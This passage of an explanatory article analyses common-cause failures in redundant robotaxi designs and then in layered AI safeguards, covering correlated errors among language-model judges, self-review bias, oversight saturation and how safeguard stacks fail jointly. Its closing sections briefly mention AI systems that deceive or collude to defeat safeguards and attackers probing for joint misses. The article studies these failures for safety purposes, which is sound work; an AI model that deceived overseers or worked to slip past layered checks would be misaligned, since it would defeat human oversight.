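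Staggering requests helps with a sudden burst. If all 500 cars send a request at once, the last answer comes after about 21 minutes. Spread over half an hour, the requests arrive at 17 a minute, which 12 people can handle. Staggering suits cars that can keep driving or are already parked. Delaying a request from a car stopped in a junction doesn't help, so staff should answer it first, along with requests from any cars blocking others. Neither staggering nor prioritizing helps if requests exceed capacity for hours, as in the example with one request per 3 minutes.

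A second mobile carrier protects against the failure of the first one's network, but the protection is weaker the more the two share. The beta-factor formula applies here as well. If each link is down for 1 hour in 1,000 and the outages are independent, a car loses both for 1 hour in a million. If a tenth of each carrier's outages also disable the other, that rises to about 1 hour in 10,000. Carriers often use the same masts, cables and electricity supply, and in a blackout the backup batteries at many masts will run down at around the same time. A satellite link would avoid the masts, but every route ends at the company's data centre. If the fault in Wuhan lay there, a second carrier would have made no difference.

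More staff, or staff reassigned from other duties, would shorten the queue for remote help when the network links still work. A second data centre would remove one more common cause of failure, unless both centres run the same faulty update. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that consider these failures together: lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and roads blocked by the cars. Such plans have to include city officials, since police ended up managing the traffic in both San Francisco and Wuhan.

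## How channels are kept independent and how the claim is argued

Separate software, chips, power supplies, maps and sensors make channels A and B less likely to fail together. But the car can obey only one set of commands at once, so designers also have to decide which part checks which and what happens when the channels disagree. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018) that duplicating the main driving function may keep more cars in service without making them easier to prove safe. Each copy is as hard to verify as the original, common causes of failure remain, and differently built channels need a rule for settling disagreements.

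### The main designs

One design uses three complete channels and a voter. The channels run different programs, so their planned paths differ slightly even when all three work, and the voter checks whether any two paths are close enough rather than identical. If no two are, the car follows a stopping path that it stored earlier. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the voter also accepts commands from a channel that is the only one still producing them, with nothing to correct those commands if they are wrong.

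Another family of designs has one channel that drives, a checker that checks its plans, and a fallback that can stop the car. Some versions use a single checker for both the driving channel and the fallback, while a layered version gives each its own. In AD-EYE, a Swedish design, the checker sets limits for the driving channel and the fallback takes over if the driving channel breaks them, but nothing checks the fallback's own path.

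Törngren and colleagues want simple, transparent algorithms to do the checking and stopping. A channel simple enough to be free of faults would remove the need to estimate failure correlation, but most of these checkers are not that simple. A checker needs its own world model to judge whether a path is safe, and Drago and colleagues class all the checkers in their study as complex parts that common causes can affect.

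Mobileye separates its channels by sensor. The camera channel is the main channel, and the radar–lidar channel is the backup (Mobileye, *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*, 2020).

Another option is to compare the channels' world models and plans while the car drives. Daruma, a version by Fu and colleagues, tests each channel's planned path against every channel's world model, so three channels give nine estimates of collision risk.

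| Design | How the car chooses | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Three channels with a vote | Two similar paths win | Two channels that make the same mistake |
| Driving channel, checker and fallback | The checker accepts or rejects the driving channel's path | An object that the driving channel and the checker both miss |
| Camera channel and radar–lidar channel | Depends on the rule for combining them | Weather that affects both, and tasks that only cameras can do |
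| Cross-channel comparison | The path with the lowest risk across all world models | An object missing from every world model, or a bug in the comparison |

All four also share the brakes, the steering and the road surface.

### Which channel to believe

Suppose channel A detects a pedestrian and channel B does not. The car could stop whenever either channel reports an obstacle, or only when both do. The table assumes that each channel misses 1 real obstacle in 10,000, reports a nonexistent one on 1 clear stretch of road in 10,000, and makes both kinds of error independently of the other channels.

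| Rule | Missed obstacles, per million obstacles | Needless stops, per million clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 100 | 100 |
| Two channels, stop if either reports | 0.01 | 200 |
| Two channels, stop only if both report | 200 | 0.01 |
| Three channels, stop if two report | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Stopping when either channel raises an alarm nearly eliminates misses but doubles needless stops. This trade-off is worse when obstacles are rare. If 1 stretch in 1,000 contains an obstacle, the second channel prevents one miss every 10 million stretches and causes about 1,000 extra stops over the same distance.

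In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked for Intel and Mobileye, regards false detections mainly as a matter of comfort, because a needless stop causes no crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. But Weast also writes that human drivers often follow too closely. False alarms can also weaken safety indirectly, as when Uber delayed its car's emergency braking by a second because of them.

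A vote among three channels does well on both counts if their errors are independent, but it works only for questions with two answers, such as whether to brake. Asked where the lane is, three channels may give three different positions, leaving no majority. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, propose an alternative called Primary–Guardian–Fallback. The Primary predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's prediction.

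This arrangement gives a wrong answer if the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, or if the Fallback is wrong and the Guardian rejects the Primary. In other words, it fails exactly when at least two of the three parts fail, just like a majority vote. If each part fails with probability ε and the failures are independent:

P(system fails) ≈ 3ε²

With ε at 1 in 1,000, that is 3 failures in a million. If the errors of each pair of parts instead have a correlation of 0.01, the figure can rise to about 33 in a million. Mobileye states in its slides that the result is conditional on independence. The method therefore provides a way to choose among three different answers but does not solve the problem of shared errors.

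### Four highway designs in simulation

Drago and colleagues compared four designs for a Level 4 highway system: the three-channel vote, a single monitor for both the driving channel and the fallback, the layered design, and AD-EYE. They modelled each as a set of parts that fail at random and calculated the probability that the car would still be working, safely stopped or in danger after up to 35,000 hours.

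Every complex part, such as a channel or a checker, failed once in 100,000 hours on average. Voters and selectors failed a tenth as often, always independently and by producing no output. No part was repaired after it failed. In the baseline, common causes accounted for 12.5% of complex-part failures, and 30% of failed complex parts gave wrong output instead of none. The stored stopping path, used only when no part could choose a command, brought the car to a safe stop 85% of the time.

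The three-channel vote also required an assumption about how often healthy channels disagree so much that no two match. The researchers tried once in a million hours, once in 100,000 and once in 10,000. The table ranks the results, with 1 as the best.

| Design | Avoiding danger up to 35,000 hours | Staying in service | Ending in a safe stop, given unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered, a checker for each channel | 1 | 3 | Among the lowest |
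| One monitor for both | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Vote, rare disagreement | 3 | 1 or 2 | Among the lowest |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Vote, medium disagreement | 5 | 1 or 2 | Among the lowest |
| Vote, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 | 3 |

No design is best on every measure, because a car that keeps driving after a first failure is exposed to a second. The layered and voting designs both continue with fewer working parts, so they do worse as operating hours increase. The single-monitor design stops at the first failure, which reduces availability but limits the danger. A robotaxi that goes to a workshop after every fault should stay within the shorter operating times, where the layered design did best.

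Disagreement between healthy channels had a surprisingly large effect. If they disagree once in 10,000 hours and 15% of stored stops fail, these disagreements lead to danger 1.5 times in 100,000 hours, while a given channel starts to produce wrong commands only 0.3 times in 100,000 hours. On these assumptions, unnecessary emergency stops are a bigger hazard than the failures the vote is meant to catch. The true rate of disagreement for three differently built driving systems is unknown and could well be higher than any value in the study.

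The results for common causes seem to contradict the rest of the evidence on redundancy. When the researchers raised the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 20%, the average time until the car stopped working became longer, the ranking on that measure stayed the same, and the long-run split between safe and dangerous endings barely changed. (The paper gives the upper value as 20% in one place and 15% in another.)

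Suppose a design has three complex parts and stops at the first failure. The model keeps each part's total failure rate fixed, so a larger share of common-cause failures means fewer separate failure events. There are about 2.6 per 100,000 hours at a 20% share, compared with 2.9 at 5%. Julitz and colleagues found the same effect for systems that need all their components. Even at a 20% share, only about 8% of first failures come from a common cause, and the stored stop still works in 85% of those cases, so common causes defeat it in roughly 1 in 100 first failures.

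That reassuring result depends on the stored stop being independent of whatever disabled the channels. A voltage fault that shuts down both computers may also cut power to the brake controllers, and a stopping path planned before the vehicle enters a fog bank may lead into an undetected car. The model also treats failures as random events with a constant rate, whereas whether a system misses a lorry depends on the scene. Drago and colleagues could not check the results against data from real systems and describe them as indicative. The study is useful for comparing how designs respond to failures, but it is weak evidence that common causes matter little.

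### Tests of cross-channel comparison

Fu and colleagues tested whether different driving systems fail at different times. They ran Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot through the same 11 scenarios at a simulated crossroads in clear weather. A script drove the car, and each system only reported what it detected and planned. They counted 42 errors, including 23 missed objects, of which Apollo missed two, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17.

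Apollo was the most capable of the three, but the others sometimes did better. In one run, Apollo detected a fast-moving cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto tracked the cyclist from the moment the bicycle reached the junction. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cut across, which could have caused needless emergency braking.

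Comparing plans with world models can also correct a bad vote. In an example from Fu and colleagues, one channel plans to stop for a child crossing the street and two plan to continue, although one of those two has also detected the child. A simple vote would let the car continue, but checking that channel's path against its own world model would reveal the danger. The comparison can also avoid needless stops when channels disagree, since passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be safe.

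These tests support using different channels, but they are small. Autoware.Auto was built for parking and openpilot for highway driving, so neither was meant for a city junction. The researchers ran the three systems one after another and never let a comparison program switch control between them. They did not report how many objects all three missed, which is the number that matters most for common-cause failure.

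The researchers accept that some insufficiencies will be common to every channel, and say the car must then brake or hand over to a human. It can do so only if something alerts it, and comparing the channels will not reveal a lorry that is missing from all three world models. The tests also revealed a shared cause of failure in the equipment. When the graphics processor was short of capacity, it could drop a video frame, and the driving software then missed objects. A busy junction could overload a processor shared by several channels just when they have most to detect.

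*The Safety Shell* (2023) simulates the choice of channel. Its program selects a channel based on an order of preference and the last moment at which the car could still intervene safely. This gives a channel time to correct a brief error before control passes to another channel. In numerical simulations, the method was as safe as existing designs or safer, and a third channel helped when more than one channel had insufficiencies at once. The paper leaves false alarms and possible deadlocks for later study, so it does not show how often such a car would stop unnecessarily.

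### Dependent failure analysis on the two-channel car

Before relying on redundancy, engineers who follow ISO 26262 carry out a dependent failure analysis. They list everything the channels share or that connects them, including components, information, surroundings, suppliers, tools and the people who design and maintain the car. For each item, they ask how it could make both channels fail, add a measure that prevents the joint failure or limits its effects, and write down why the remaining risk is acceptable.

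The table applies this procedure to the imaginary robotaxi, using remedies that suit a B channel whose only job is to stop the car.

| What A and B share | How it could defeat both | Measure | What remains to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power converter | Low voltage restarts both computers | A battery and a fast isolating switch for B | A switch that sticks or a worn-out battery |
| Processor type | A design error stops or misleads both | Another maker's chip, operating system and compiler for B | Technology that both makers license |
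| Master clock | A jump in time makes both reject their readings | Each computer checks the signal against its own clock | Errors too small for that check |
| Command network | A faulty device blocks both channels' commands | A second network that the device cannot reach | Damage to the brakes themselves |
| Updates | A bad release reaches both | Update B several days after A | Faults that appear later |
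| Training data | Both miss the same unusual object | B stops for any solid object in its path | Objects that B's sensors miss |
| Map | Both follow a lane that has moved | B uses only visible lane lines and free space | Snow and unmarked roads |
| Fog | Both lose sight of a stopped car | Slow down when sensor range shrinks | A sudden fog bank |

Engineers have to repeat the analysis after adding measures, because a measure can create a new shared part. For example, the isolating switch must not be able to cut power to A and B together. Engineers also have to identify the shared items themselves, because the procedure does not reveal any they leave out. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, since many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated.

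The last three rows of the table fall mainly under ISO 21448 and need a different kind of evidence. An engineer can confirm from a circuit diagram that B has its own battery, but cannot tell from any diagram how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe BMW's approach to safety for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 is enough, because ISO 26262 requires engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for perception, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn a safety target for the car into targets for its components. They instead measure how each component performs and then simulate the whole car.

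A simplified example in their paper shows that calculating a failure rate from components takes much less data than testing the whole system, but relies on assuming that the components fail independently. Three sensors face 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. One sensor misses nobody, another misses one person and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the vote fails about 11 times in a million. Testing the vote directly would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

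But the three totals do not show whether two sensors missed the same person. If they did, the vote has already failed once in 1,000 encounters, and the estimate of 11 in a million is far too low. The test data are enough to check this, because the sensors faced the same pedestrians. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first illustration, and their full framework includes a separate step for dependent performance.

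### Mobileye's case for multiplying failure rates

Mobileye states in its safety methodology that, with separate camera and radar–lidar subsystems, the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. In Weast's example, if each subsystem has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target of 10 million. A hundred test cars could verify the 10,000 hours for each subsystem in a few months, whereas testing the combined system directly would be infeasible.

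The multiplication holds only if the two channels almost never fail on the same scene. Each channel must also be able to handle every safety-critical task alone, the program that chooses between them must add few failures of its own, and any shared map or computer must be far more reliable than either channel.

The calculation is very sensitive to the first condition. If the two channels' failures have a correlation of just 0.01, they fail together about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million. Weast points out that a million cars with that failure rate would have one accident every hour, which society might not accept.

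To meet the target of 10 million hours, the two channels may share at most 1 in 1,000 of their failures. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the camera channel and find that none were shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, or 34 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Weast dismissed a direct test of 10 million hours as infeasible, so multiplying the channels' failure rates reduces the company's testing only if the company assumes the channels are independent without measuring whether they are.

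Mobileye's main evidence for independence is that the sensors work differently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a company white paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), makes this argument, as quoted in *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem*, an Ars Technica article reproduced by MacSurfer: bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the two should make different mistakes, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar reporting objects that aren't there. The white paper concludes that an "approximate independency" is still likely.

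The first half of this argument is sound and is a good reason to put radar in the second channel. The second half is weaker because fog also shortens a lidar's range, so a lidar can miss the same distant car as the camera. Cao and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.40 between a camera detector and a lidar detector. Their test had no radar, so the correlation between Mobileye's channels could be much lower, but it would have to be 400 times lower to meet the required 0.001.

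Mobileye also cites its testing, which in 2020 used one fleet with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Testing separate fleets can show how often each channel fails, but not how often both fail together, because their cars don't encounter the same scene at the same time. Mobileye later built prototypes that carry both subsystems, and testing those could reveal joint failures. Neither the safety methodology nor Weast's paper reports how many scenes there were in which both subsystems failed.

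Shashua has compared the approach to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely it is that both crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs inside the phones but less well for outside causes, since both phones lose signal in the same tunnel.

Koopman told a reporter in 2017 that it was hard to believe the channels would be as independent as the white paper assumed, and that somebody had to demonstrate it. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid objected that combining the two channels needs more code, which brings more bugs. The article also mentions that a camera-only Mobileye test car drove through a red light during a television demonstration. Radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so for that task the second channel offers no independent check, and no failure rate to multiply with the camera's.

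Mobileye has a good argument for training the channels separately, regardless of how correlated they are. Its slides describe an artificial task with three sensors, two easy to learn from and one hard. Training on each sensor separately and then taking a vote reduces the error to the order of ε². The error of a single network trained on all three stays at ε for a very long time, because the network relies on the easy sensors and learns the hard one slowly. This is consistent with the camera–radar tests in which fused networks made little use of their radar.

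Mobileye has more recently put less weight on the failure rate alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient, and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026. The recommendation is evidence about how the company manages safety, but it doesn't show how often the channels fail together.

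### What the crash record adds

The best argument against this pessimism is that driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Measuring crash rates doesn't require assuming that the channels are independent, because the crash record already includes the effects of every shared bug, map error and fog bank the cars have encountered.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the largest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises the results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

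Waymo's own, more recent figures cover about 221 million miles (355 million km) driven without a driver through March 2026. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The 94% reduction corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Even if Waymo was lucky and the long-run average over that distance is closer to 9 crashes, the reduction would still exceed 80%.

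Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, but insurance claims support its findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash across all the companies that report to NHTSA. It cannot give crash rates, but it reports that its results are consistent with Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections.

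This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they usually drive. It also means that common-cause failures have done little physical harm so far. But Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so the figures are weak evidence about freeways, where its cars entered closed construction zones. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. At the 2019 German rate of one death per 250 million kilometres, human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over the whole distance.

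The record is much weaker evidence about rare events that affect many cars at once. Miles are a good measure of exposure to hazards that each car meets separately, such as another driver running a red light, but exposure to a citywide blackout or a faulty update depends on how many such events have occurred. If the fleet doubles, it covers twice as many miles in a year but goes through the same number of blackouts.

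CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars, driving more than 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. If one event every ten years on average, such as a bad update, caused 460 serious crashes in a single day, it would cancel the entire benefit over the decade. That many crashes would involve about one in ten of Waymo's present cars. There would still be a 90% chance of no such event in any given year and a 61% chance of none in five years, and until one happened the crash record would look as good as it does now. Nothing suggests that such an event is this likely, but the average crash rate can't rule it out.

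A long record also covers many versions of the software. The benchmark rate for human drivers is about one serious crash in 4 million miles, so a week without one provides almost no evidence about an update installed at the start of that week.

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. The San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage blocked streets without any reported injuries, and an ambulance delayed by stopped robotaxis would not appear in crash statistics. Companies could report such events separately, with the number of cars affected, the cause and the time needed to clear the road. They could also rehearse them before a real outage, for example by cutting the network link to several hundred simulated cars at once.

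## What driving evidence suggests about layered AI safeguards

Companies that build general AI systems also combine several imperfect safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. Developers are adopting it to limit the harm when a single safeguard fails, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a typical stack, in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release. AI agents, which can run commands and edit files by themselves, may also have a second model that checks each action and a person who approves the risky ones.

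Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic behind layering safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

Most of the shared causes that defeat channels A and B have a counterpart in such a stack.

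| Shared cause in driving | Counterpart in AI safeguards | What can pass every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors trained on similar images | Models trained on much the same public text | A mistake that all the models learned |
| The same program on both computers | One model as both worker and checker | An error the model does not recognise |
| One chip supplier | One vendor, or two products built on one base model | A flaw in that vendor's training or updates |
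| A remote operator who sees only what the car's cameras show | A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Many cars asking for help at once | Many actions waiting for approval at once | A dangerous action approved in haste |

Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an organisation chart is a poor guide to these dependencies. Two companies can have separate staff, managers and budgets and still license the same model. Even models from different vendors usually learn from overlapping public text and code.

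### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies and designs.

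These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. They measure how often the two wrong answers match, which matters for voting, but not how often both models are wrong, which matters in a system that fails only when every layer misses the problem. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would appear to share a mistake.

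A buyer can't tell from brand names whether two models fail independently. When one model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Researchers who compared the models knew of no published link between them.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are with a score that corrects for accuracy:

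similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance, so independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. Nine models graded the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models similar to themselves, including models from other companies, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate model from another family. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

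Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

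equivalent votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" were reasonable disagreements. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

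Other tests give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

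### One model as worker and checker

A model that reviews its own work is the closest counterpart to running one program on both computers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own. When models rated code patches in a new conversation, they scored a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. When they rated patches they had just written in the same conversation, they did so only 89% to 92% of the time.

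Reviewing the patch in a new conversation is an easy way to remove this bias. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias by itself. But a new conversation removes only this bias, and a reviewer with the same training as the author can still share any mistake that comes from that training.

Self-review can still catch many flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs with security flaws that a mathematical tool had proved, and had each one checked for vulnerabilities by the model that wrote it. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. They had known enough to detect most of the flaws but had not applied that knowledge while writing the programs.

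A high detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a larger test, had ten newer models each review 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones written for the same requests. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Every model rejected wrong code at most 15 percentage points more often than correct code. The models differed mainly in how readily they rejected code, not in how well they distinguished wrong code from correct code. They might have done better with more information about what the code was meant to do.

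### Safeguards measured together

Few researchers have run several safeguards on the same cases and counted how often they missed the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for five safeguards, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

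An action counts as missed in the table unless at least one layer blocked it outright, even if a layer referred it to a human. The last column and some of the single-layer rates used to compute it are calculated from Yang's counts.

| Safeguards | Actions missed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One judge (Claude Opus) | 10.9% | – |
| Two judges (Claude Opus and Haiku) | 6.3% | 1.5% |
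| All four judges | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed rules and all four judges | 0.4% | 0.004% |

The rules alone missed 13.9% of the actions, more than Claude Opus did. But adding them to Opus removed almost nine-tenths of its misses, while adding a second judge removed less than half. The rules with one judge also did better than four judges together. The typical error correlation was 0.43 between two judges and about 0.01 between the rules and a judge. The correlation between judges is close to the 0.40 that Cao and colleagues measured between a camera and a lidar detector.

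Adding a judge from a different vendor barely helped. Yang tested one from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, and its errors correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as those judges' errors correlated with one another. Improving one layer did not necessarily improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

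The evidence that the rules are nearly independent is weaker than the table suggests. Of the 560 actions, 473 came from collections that the developers had used to tune or correct the rules. On the other 87, which covered unfamiliar subjects, the rules missed 53%. On another research team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang's own formal test did not establish independence, and nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the safeguards.

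In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards on two older open models under deliberate attack. They first ran the same attack twice on an unprotected model. The two runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. The experiment could not distinguish the correlation between any pair of safeguards from this baseline, so it gave no evidence that any two protected against different things. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were harder to defend against than others, whatever the safeguard. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs.

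Testing the layers separately made the full stack look better than it was. The stack let through more attacks than the separate results implied and, in one comparison, refused 83% of harmless requests rather than the predicted 60%.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Researchers cannot run safeguards that are part of a model's training side by side on 560 cases. Dung and Mai instead compared seven alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system behave as people intend) against seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that only pretends to share human goals, and a model that learns the wrong lesson from its safety training.

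Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In a variant, another AI does the rating. In "weak-to-strong" training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three share five of the seven weaknesses, and that the second and third also share a sixth, collusion between AI systems. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent safeguards would give.

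Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only weakness they clearly share is that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Like the dependent failure analysis that car engineers carry out, this comparison lists possible common causes without showing how often they occur. Some of the ratings are also uncertain. For example, the summary table rates one technique, iterated amplification, as not prone to deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating risk.

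### Human reviewers and their queues

People add a different kind of layer, and their errors seem less alike than those of language models. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same sentence pairs, compared with just over two for the nine models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters.

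This advantage depends on the reviewer forming a separate opinion. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary may be unable to detect what the agent misunderstood, just as Waymo's remote staff cannot see past mud on a camera.

Agents can also produce more work than people can properly review, so that people start approving it automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited when staff fell behind. An agent can wait too, but its owner then loses the speed that made it attractive, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve faster.

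*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person reviewing 125 agent actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions, chosen by an AI risk score, let 42% of them through. The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, and Turan did not test real reviewers. But the simulation does show that sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe if the extra cases use up the attention that the dangerous ones need.

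*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Impact is a good criterion because a fixed rule can often detect it, for example by flagging any command that deletes data. Uncertainty is a worse criterion if the AI system estimates its own, because mistakes the system is confident about then never reach a person.

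### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Automated driving systems have several advantages that AI safeguards usually lack. One is that a radar and a camera measure different physical things, whereas most safeguards around a language model read the same text. The safeguards can process that text in different ways, as Yang's rules and judges did, but none of them can recover an important fact that the text omits.

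Feedback on AI safeguards is also slower and less complete than feedback on driving. When a car fails to detect a lorry, the mistake usually becomes clear within seconds, but a subtle flaw in a program may stay hidden for years, and if every safeguard missed it, the company records a success. Waymo can compare its crashes over more than 200 million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads. General AI systems do very different kinds of work, and there is no record of past cases of the worst harms people fear from them.

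A robotaxi also stays within its operational design domain, while people ask a general AI system for almost anything. This can make safeguards much less reliable, as with the rules that missed about 6% of dangerous actions on familiar subjects and 53% on unfamiliar ones.

The most important difference from driving is that someone may deliberately search for cases on which all the safeguards fail together, whereas hazards such as fog arise by chance. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary cases describes only how often the safeguards fail by chance. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing every layer, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The AI system itself might also work against the safeguards. Dung and Mai's list of failure conditions includes deception and collusion, which have no counterpart between channels A and B of the robotaxi.

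Driving evidence therefore supports caution about layered AI safeguards more than confidence in them. If even a camera and a lidar miss many of the same objects, there is little reason to assume that two language models fail independently. Waymo's good crash record doesn't show that layered AI safeguards are safe, because that record comes from feedback and a limited domain, which those safeguards lack.

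### The best case for stacking

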